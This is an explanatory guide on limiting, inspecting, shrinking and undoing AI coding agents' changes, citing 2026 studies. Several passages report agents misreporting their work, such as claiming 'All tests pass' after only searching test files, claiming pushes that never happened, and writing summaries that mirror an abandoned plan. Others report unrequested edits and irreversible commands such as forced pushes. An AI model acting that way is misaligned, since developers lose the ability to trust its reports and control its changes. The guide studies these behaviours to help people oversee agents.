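Developers can avoid repeating these limits in every request by putting them in a rules file, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the harness adds to the model's prompt. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) cites a census in which 26.3% of 22,854 popular GitHub projects had agent instructions.

Context files such as AGENTS.md don't clearly help agents write correct code. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) found that agents followed the instructions well but didn't solve significantly more tasks. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) found no measurable gain in correctness in three Python projects, and suggested that developers might get more from splitting up tasks. A rule in these files could still keep a diff small, but neither result tests that. In the first study, the files also led agents to test and explore more, so some rules may make changes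 bigger.

Agents seem to follow rules least when developers would most want them to. According to *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026), agents tended to follow the rules less as they wrote more code in a session, and least when restructuring several components. The length of the rules file, from 25 to 500 lines, made no detectable difference. Shortening a long file may therefore not help much, although removing outdated or contradictory rules still makes sense.

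Automatic checks outside the model work better than rules in the prompt. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) reports that a system called ContextCov, which turns written rules into such checks, reached 88.3% compliance, compared with 67.0% when the rules were only in the prompt. This matters because broken instructions were the most common type of problem in Tang and colleagues' sessions. To limit the size of a change, a short script can count the changed files after each turn and warn the user if there are more than three. The script should not block the change, because the nine-file rename would also exceed the limit.

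### A vague request made specific

Suppose the developer types, "The timeout setting has a confusing name. Can you clean it up?" The assistant has to choose the new name and decide what "clean up" includes. A bounded version might read:

> Rename the setting `timeout` to `request_timeout` everywhere this project uses it. I expect this to affect nine files. List the files first and wait for my approval. Change only the name, and leave default values, formatting and unrelated variables alone. Run the existing tests, but don't add new ones. If the rename needs any other change, or something outside the project may use the old name, tell me before you edit.

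| Clause | What it helps prevent |
|---|---|
| Rename the setting to `request_timeout` | The assistant picks another name or redesigns the settings |
| Everywhere this project uses it | A partial rename breaks the program |
| I expect nine files | A missing or additional file goes unnoticed |
| List them first and wait | The assistant edits files on the basis of a bad search |
| Change only the name | The diff also contains tidying, a new default value or a different variable that happened to be called `timeout` |
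| Run the existing tests, but don't add new ones | The assistant skips the check, or gives the developer another file to review |
| Tell me before you edit | The assistant adds a workaround, or a script on another machine stops working without warning |

The developer also knows from the request what to expect in the diff. If each file uses the setting once, the diff should remove nine lines and add nine, and any other result is worth checking. Nobody has tested this wording, and the assistant can't know about every outside script. A developer who trusts the search could drop the approval step.

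### Interrupting and correcting

Users can also stop the assistant during a turn, but they seldom do. In the Claude Code sessions in SWE-chat, Baumann and colleagues found that users interrupted about 4.5% of turns. After about 46% of prompts, users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure, so most steering came after the agent had finished. The median turn lasted about 20 seconds, which rarely gave users time to notice a problem and stop the agent.

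The 46% covers complaints of every kind, not just those about large or unrequested changes. It is also far higher than the 5 to 13 episodes per 100 turns that Tang and colleagues counted, probably because Baumann and colleagues included milder corrections.

Interrupting the agent also has risks. Among the 50 sessions with the lowest success ratings, one of the most common problems was that the user stopped the agent and ended the session before the agent had produced anything useful. Stopping the agent halfway through the rename could also leave some files with the old name and others with the new one.

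### Editing the same code as the agent

Some users correct the code themselves instead. *SWE-Touch* (Tan, Meng and colleagues, 2026) found that 59% of SWE-chat sessions contain code changes attributed to the user, though these changes were not necessarily made during a turn. The agent can also modify a file while the user is working on it, which annoyed one developer in Huang and colleagues' study.

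Tan and colleagues tested how agents cope with conflicting edits by running nine models on 200 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Up to three times per task, when the agent reached the relevant code, a simulated user made a small edit there that conflicted with the task and sent a message about it. In the page-list example, the user might change another part of the program to pass in one more than the last page number. If the agent then corrects the function as planned, the list for a ten-page document will include an eleventh page.

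These edits lowered the average resolve rate by 7.7 percentage points. The weakest model lost 16.5 points, while GPT-5.5 lost only 1.3 and Claude Opus 4.8 lost 1.8. Both stronger models lost more on the longer DeepSWE tasks, where Opus 4.8 fell from 56% to 46% and GPT-5.5 from 64% to 56%, although that test had only 25 tasks.

Conflicting edits seem to cause the trouble, rather than interruptions in general. When the simulated user made small edits compatible with the task, the average resolve rate of seven models fell by only 0.1 points. Telling the agent about a conflicting edit didn't reliably help. Of four models that Tan and colleagues tested with and without such a message, three did slightly worse with it.

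In 63.3% of the cases where a conflicting edit turned a success into a failure, the agent had left the user's code in place. The researchers designed the edits to be wrong, so the result overstates the risk of ordinary edits, where the user may be right and the agent's plan out of date. It is still probably safer for a user who wants to change direction to stop the turn, make the edit and restate the task than to expect the agent to notice the change.

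### When limits cost more than they save

Limits take time to write and check. In Felder and colleagues' experiment, reviewing and revising a plan took an average of 8.2 minutes in the ordinary plan modes and 18.0 minutes in Waypoint. If an unwanted change takes an hour to untangle, an 8.2-minute review must prevent such a change in more than about one task in seven to save time. That is plausible for a feature that touches many files in an unfamiliar project. For the one-line page-list fix, reading the diff is faster, and some of Felder and colleagues' interviewees skipped plans for small changes for the same reason.

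A limit can also be too strict, as when Liu, Liu and colleagues held agents to the literal instruction. If the developer doesn't yet know what the task involves, it is better to ask the assistant to investigate without editing and set the limits afterwards.

A large diff may not matter in an experiment that the developer plans to throw away. For a simple rename, the code editor's rename command may be quicker than prompting the assistant, as long as the developer also searches for uses of the name that the command can't recognise, such as those in configuration files.

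## Inspecting, shrinking and undoing a finished change

Even with limits, a finished change will sometimes cover many files. Git can show which files differ and restore most of them if the developer committed the earlier work first. The assistant's summary helps explain the change but can't replace the list of files. Automatic clean-up removes between a third and two-thirds of the unneeded code, but also removes some needed code.

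Suppose a developer asks for a button that exports the page list to a file. The assistant works for several minutes, changes eight files and reports that the export works.

### Finding out what changed

The most useful step is to commit all existing work before the agent's turn. Any later difference from that commit then comes from the turn or from edits the developer made in the meantime. The agent may also make commits. SWE-chat (Baumann et al.) found that an agent's last step before replying was most often a git or GitHub command, typically to commit or push the result. The developer should therefore compare the files with the commit made before the turn, which may no longer be the latest one.

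The command `git diff --stat`, followed by that commit's identifier, lists the changed files and the number of lines changed in each. It omits new files that git isn't tracking yet, so the developer should run `git add --all` first. For the export button, the list might look like this (the files are invented):

```
docs/export.md          34
export/button.py        41
export/writer.py        67
pages/numbers.py         2
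server/login.py          9
settings/defaults.py     4
tests/test_button.py    58
tests/test_writer.py    83
```

The list takes a few seconds to read and shows a change to the login code, which an export button shouldn't need. Those nine lines are worth checking before the 67 in `writer.py`, where the developer expected new code.

Some evidence supports inspecting edits in unexpected places first. Goel and colleagues found that about 18% of agents' code blocks on SWE-bench Verified were outside every function that the developers' own fix had touched. Block size predicted which blocks these were no better than chance, so reading the biggest blocks first is a poor way to find them. An edit in an unexpected place can still be necessary, like the deleted line in the page-list repair.

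The next step is to separate the tests from the code. Tests make up 141 of the 298 changed lines in the example, and agents edited a test file in 81.5% of the successful changes that Goel and colleagues studied. Adding `-- . ':(exclude)tests'` to the diff command hides the tests folder, so the developer can read the code first.

The tests need a different check. The developer can temporarily restore the old code and run the new tests to see whether they fail. This matters because agents wrote most of their tests after the fix, and few had shown a test failing and then passing. The agents' tests also caught 73.2% of the artificial bugs in needed code but only 31.2% of those in unneeded code, so passing tests are weaker evidence that the unneeded code works than that the fix does.

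### What the final diff leaves out

The diff still omits anything the assistant wrote and then replaced. In SWE-chat, agents overwrote about 8% of their own lines before the user committed the work. Most of this history doesn't matter, but it can explain odd code. For example, if the assistant tried and failed to install a standard export library, then wrote 67 lines of its own instead, the diff would show only the 67 lines.

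*FlightRecorder* (Dick, Bliem and colleagues, 2026) presents a VS Code extension that records these intermediate versions. The extension monitors Copilot's log and, when the agent edits a file, saves a snapshot to a separate git repository in the background. Each snapshot includes the time, the affected files and an identifier for the request that led to the edit. A viewer colours each character of the code according to the edit that introduced it. In one function from the trial, the colours showed a first version followed by later edits that added optional parameters, probably for two extra features. An ordinary diff of the whole session would have shown one block of new code.

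FlightRecorder can miss versions that last only a few seconds, because it combines edits made in quick succession into one snapshot. It also misses edits the agent makes through the command line. Dick and colleagues tried it with 18 students and had to discard the data from two of them, one of whom had used the command-line version of Copilot. In another session, FlightRecorder recorded none of the agent's edits for about half an hour because the agent was working through the command line. The trial tested whether the tool could collect data and didn't measure whether it helped anyone understand the code.

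Dick and colleagues suggest that reviewers start with the parts the agent revised most, since repeated changes may signal trouble. This might help reviewers find mistakes, but probably wouldn't help them much to find surplus code. Goel and colleagues found that 29% of the code blocks agents wrote while revising a fix were unneeded, compared with 25% of those from the first attempt.

### Whether to trust the assistant's summary

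Reading the assistant's closing message is much quicker than reading a diff. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared the final messages of 5,115 SWE-chat sessions with logs of the agents' actions. On average, the message referred to only 9.4% of the agent's actions. The median session had 59 actions, and the median message made four claims.

This sounds worse than it is, because many of the actions were searches, file reads and routine commands that a developer doesn't need to hear about. The figure also compares one message with a whole session. Sessions in the current dataset average about 13 prompts, so earlier messages may have covered much of the rest. The figure doesn't measure how many changed files or lines the summaries left out.

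Some claims had no matching action, which is more worrying. One agent reported "All tests pass" when it had only searched the test files. Another said it had pushed its changes, but the log contained no push. We don't know how common this is, because the AI model that checked the claims agreed with a human coder on only 56% of a sample of 99. The coder judged 36 of those claims to be supported, but the sample wasn't representative, since it left out claims that simple text matching could settle and was chosen to cover each type of verdict. In a separate analysis cited by Baumann and colleagues, the research group Transluce found that agents oversold their success in 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions.

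Developers still need to check a finished change even if they approved the plan beforehand. The further an agent departed from its plan, the more its final message resembled the plan rather than the work it had done (rank correlation 0.55). This measure is rough because it compares only broad types of action, such as reading and writing.

Descriptions of pull requests look much more reliable. Ogenrwot and Businge used language models to score how closely each description matched its diff in meaning, with 1 as a perfect match. The median score was 0.94 for agents and 0.93 for people with one model, and 0.83 and 0.81 with another. But a high score doesn't establish that a description is accurate. In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026), Gong, Pinna and colleagues tested a similar method on 600 pull requests that people had labelled. Only 8%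 of the descriptions it flagged as mismatched really were.

Gong and colleagues instead checked whether the description suited the size of the change in length, mentioned file types that had actually changed, and fitted the type of task. By this measure, 1.7% of 23,247 agent pull requests had clearly mismatched descriptions. The true share is probably somewhat higher, since the measure missed 45% of the mismatches in the labelled sample. Rates ranged from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for Copilot. Some of Copilot's mismatched pull requests may have been unfinished drafts. Only 3.4% of them were merged, and the researchers advise reviewers to watch for empty diffs and work-in-progress labels.

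The researchers also sorted 432 descriptions that were at least partly wrong. The most common problem, found in 45.4%, was describing changes that weren't in the code. Another 22.0% left out significant changes, which was the most common problem for refactors.

These results are consistent, because a description can be right about the main change and still omit an edit. "Fix the missing last page" would match the page-list diff well without mentioning the line deleted elsewhere. The developer can use the summary to learn what the assistant was trying to do, and then check it against the list of files. If the summary doesn't mention `login.py`, that is the first file to open. Rerunning the tests is also safer than relying on a claim that they passed.

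### Asking for a smaller version

A developer can ask the assistant to find surplus code in a finished change. Goel and colleagues had 17 models justify every block of their finished changes and drop any they couldn't justify. They also tried test-based pruning, where a program undoes each block in turn and leaves it out if the agent's own tests and the project's existing tests still pass. A developer would have these tests, unlike the benchmark's hidden tests.

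| | Self-audit | Test-based pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Precision: share of removed blocks that were unneeded | 65.7% | 46.3% |
| Recall: share of unneeded blocks that it removed | 35.5% | 67.3% |
| Changes that still passed the task's tests | 98.2% | 89.1% |

Here a block also counted as needed if the developers' version behaved the same way. If 11 of 100 blocks of code were unneeded, the self-audit would remove about four unneeded blocks and two needed ones, leaving seven unneeded blocks. Pruning would remove about seven unneeded blocks and nine needed ones, leaving four unneeded blocks.

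The example makes the self-audit look slightly better than it is. In the sample Goel and colleagues used for the self-audit, about 17 in every 100 blocks were unneeded. With only 11 in every 100, the self-audit would probably remove more needed code for each unneeded block it found.

Pruning removed some code blocks that were needed, and most of these did something that neither the agent's tests nor the project's tests checked. Each change had about two blocks, so the 100 blocks would come from roughly 50 changes, and pruning would break about five of those changes. Pruning could also be run on only 2,495 of 6,724 changes, because the others had no suitable test command or failed an initial check.

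Neither method is safe enough to apply without checking the results. Pruning makes more sense as a way to choose which blocks to check, because the developer would then examine 16 blocks instead of 100 and find seven that could be removed. The self-audit is easier to try because it needs only a prompt such as "For each block in this diff, tell me what would go wrong without it," though nobody has tested that exact wording.

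Another option is to have a second model rewrite the change. Luo and colleagues built a tool called RECAP around a 27-billion-parameter model, which they trained on 5,540 examples of long changes and their shorter versions. They applied it to changes that four coding systems produced for SWE-bench Verified. These were on average 242% larger than the developers' own changes, and RECAP cut the average excess to 4%. The table shows the results when RECAP rewrote every change, including those that failed the tests.

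| System | Size against developers', before | After | Working fixes broken | Failed fixes repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentless | +18% | −10% | 27 of 254 | 31 |
| SWE-agent | +691% | +25% | 19 of 333 | 43 |
| Moatless | +133% | +5% | 28 of 354 | 24 |
| OpenHands | +127% | −3% | 19 of 359 | 23 |

After RECAP's rewrites, the four systems together solved slightly more tasks. The number of broken fixes matters more, though, because a developer whose export button already works can only lose from a rewrite that changes its behaviour. RECAP broke 93 of 1,300 working fixes, or about 7%. In a safer mode, it kept the original whenever the new version failed the benchmark's tests. This mode broke no working fixes, each system solved between 23 and 42 more tasks, and the changes were still only about 19% larger than the developers'. But a developer wouldn't have those tests, and weaker ones would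 miss some broken rewrites.

The 242% average also depends heavily on SWE-agent, whose leftover files a developer could delete. RECAP can also write new code, which someone has to review. In one case it replaced four nearly identical blocks with a single loop, which deleting blocks could not have done. The specialised training seems to matter, because when Luo and colleagues gave the same job to Claude Sonnet 4.5 with just a prompt, each system lost between 29 and 44 solved tasks.

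### Splitting what remains

If all the parts are useful, the developer can still divide the change into smaller commits. The command `git add --patch` shows one block at a time and lets the developer choose whether to include it in the next commit. The export writer and its tests could go into one commit, the button and its tests into another, and the login edit into a third if the developer decides to keep it. Running the tests at each commit shows whether the parts work in that order.

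If the login edit later causes trouble, `git revert` can undo that commit and keep the others. The developer may have to resolve a conflict if a later commit changed the same lines.

Splitting a change automatically is riskier. When Luo and colleagues used a tool, Atomizer, to extract just the bug fix from each system's changes, the number of tasks OpenHands solved fell from 359 to 164, often because the extracted fix lacked code it depended on. A developer who splits a change by hand would normally keep the other parts, but any part merged alone could fail for the same reason.

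Reviewers can also receive the parts as a stack, which GitHub's *Stacked pull requests* describes as a chain in which each pull request builds on the one below it and shows only its own changes. The feature entered public preview in July 2026. According to GitHub's *Stacked pull requests are now in public preview* (2026), a team can merge the lower pull requests while those above stay open and adjust automatically.

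GitHub advises placing code in the same layer as whatever it depends on, or in a higher one, so for the export feature, the writer would go at the bottom and the button above it. The nine-file rename should stay in a single layer. GitHub also provides instructions for coding agents on working with stacks.

Stacks don't reduce the total amount of code to read, and a correction to a lower layer can affect every layer above it. In April, when the feature was in private preview, InfoQ (2026) listed conflicts among the feature's unsolved technical problems. Nobody appears to have measured whether reviewers understand an agent's change better when it arrives as a stack.

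### Going back to an earlier state

Many assistants now save checkpoints, which let the user restore earlier versions of files without using git. In an example from Anthropic's documentation, the user asks the assistant to refactor a file in one prompt and to add tests in a second. Restoring the checkpoint from the second prompt keeps the refactor and removes the tests.

This returns the code to an earlier point in time, so it can't remove the refactor and keep the tests. Separate commits are better here because git can undo one commit and keep the later ones.

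Checkpoints also miss some changes. Anthropic's *Rewind file changes with checkpointing* explains that they track changes made with the agent's file-editing tools. Rewinding in Claude Code doesn't undo changes made by shell commands, and CodeBuddy's *Checkpointing (Beta)* describes the same limit for another assistant. If the assistant created `writer.py` with its editing tool and deleted an old export script with the shell command `rm`, rewinding would remove `writer.py` but wouldn't restore the script.

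An experimental version of Amazon's command-line assistant Kiro stores checkpoints in a hidden git repository and can show what changed in each turn. Its documentation lists file tracking as a limitation.

A commit made before the turn covers most of these gaps, because git compares the files themselves, whichever tool changed them. It doesn't protect files that git is configured to ignore, which often include passwords and local settings, so those need a separate backup. Neither method can undo effects outside the project, such as a deleted database record or a sent email.

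Dangerous commands aren't especially rare. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found 1,148 commands that looked irreversible, such as recursive deletions and forced pushes, among about 356,000 actions. That averages about one for every five sessions, although some sessions probably had several, and many of the deletions may have removed temporary files.

### Having a second agent review it

A developer who can't read the whole diff might ask a second agent to review it. That agent can read it all in a few minutes, open related files and run the tests. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of changes later undone stayed flat as automated reviews spread, but too much else changed at the same time to attribute this to the reviews.

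The claim-checking experiment suggests that relying on such a reviewer is risky. The AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, could see the log of the agent's actions, yet it accepted 37 of the 63 claims that the human coder found unsupported. It is a small model, and a stronger one may do better. In the self-audits, models also missed almost two-thirds of the unneeded code in their own changes. A different model might catch more, but Goel and colleagues didn't test that.

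A second agent also can't check a change against what the user wanted unless someone gives it the original request. Asking it to list every edit that the request doesn't explain is probably more useful than asking whether the code looks good. The developer can then check a short list against the diff.

### Reading only the risky parts

Developers can also save time by reading closely only where a mistake would do serious harm, such as in code that handles logins, deletes data or runs commands. The danger can be in just a few lines. In one SWE-chat example, an agent wrote code that put user-supplied text into a shell command, which would let an attacker add their own commands. A developer who read every command the program runs would have had a good chance of spotting this.

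This approach depends on the developer guessing correctly where the risk is. The deleted line in the page-list repair, for example, looks harmless. Skimming the remaining code for unexpected edits takes longer but should catch some cases like this.

### Accepting code unread

Some developers accept the result if it appears to work. This is reasonable for a prototype or a script that will run once on copied data, where reading the code could take longer than replacing it. Baumann and colleagues also had an AI model rate how well SWE-chat sessions met users' requests, and 87.5% scored at least 50 out of 100. But users who abandon an agent's work often never upload the session. If these missing sessions were 20% of the total and all scored zero, the average rating would fall from 73.2 to 58.6.

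SWE-chat doesn't record whether anyone read the code. The closest substitute is to compare vibe-coding sessions, where the agent wrote nearly all the committed code, with the other sessions.

| | Person wrote all committed code | Shared | Vibe coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's lines that reached a commit | Not reported | 55.9% | 65.0% |
| Median minutes per 100 committed lines | 7.6 | 5.5 | 10.7 |
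| Security findings introduced per 1,000 lines | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.47 |

More of the agent's code survived in vibe-coding sessions, which could mean that the code was better or that users checked it less. Code counted as surviving if it reached a commit, so the figure doesn't show how long it stayed in the project. Across all sessions, users left out about 30% of the lines that agents wrote, whereas someone who accepts everything would keep those lines. When the researchers examined 100 of these deletions, 92 did not reappear in the commit in any form.

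Vibe coding also took longer per committed line than shared work. But the times exclude any coding the user did before or after the session, so they don't show that vibe coding was slower overall.

At these rates, 10,000 lines of vibe-coded work would introduce about five security findings, compared with about one for human-written code. A finding is only a warning from Semgrep, a program that searches code for known risky patterns, and many warnings may not be exploitable. A third of the findings came from a single rule that flags references in GitHub's automation files to outside code that its owner could later replace.

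The comparison may also be uneven. The rate for all commits was 0.13, barely above the rate for human-only work. If that figure pools every line, vibe-coded commits supplied at most about 6% of the lines, even though they came from 41% of sessions. The human-only commits must then have been far larger, perhaps because they included generated or copied files. Semgrep finds little in such files, so including them would make people's code look safer than it is. Developers may also have used vibe coding for different kinds of project.

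Still, the warnings are a reason to run a security scanner before accepting unread code, and to read some parts of it anyway. Unsafe handling of file paths in JavaScript was the second most common warning, at 13%. For example, if the export button lets users choose a file name, a name like `../../settings` could make the program write outside the intended folder.
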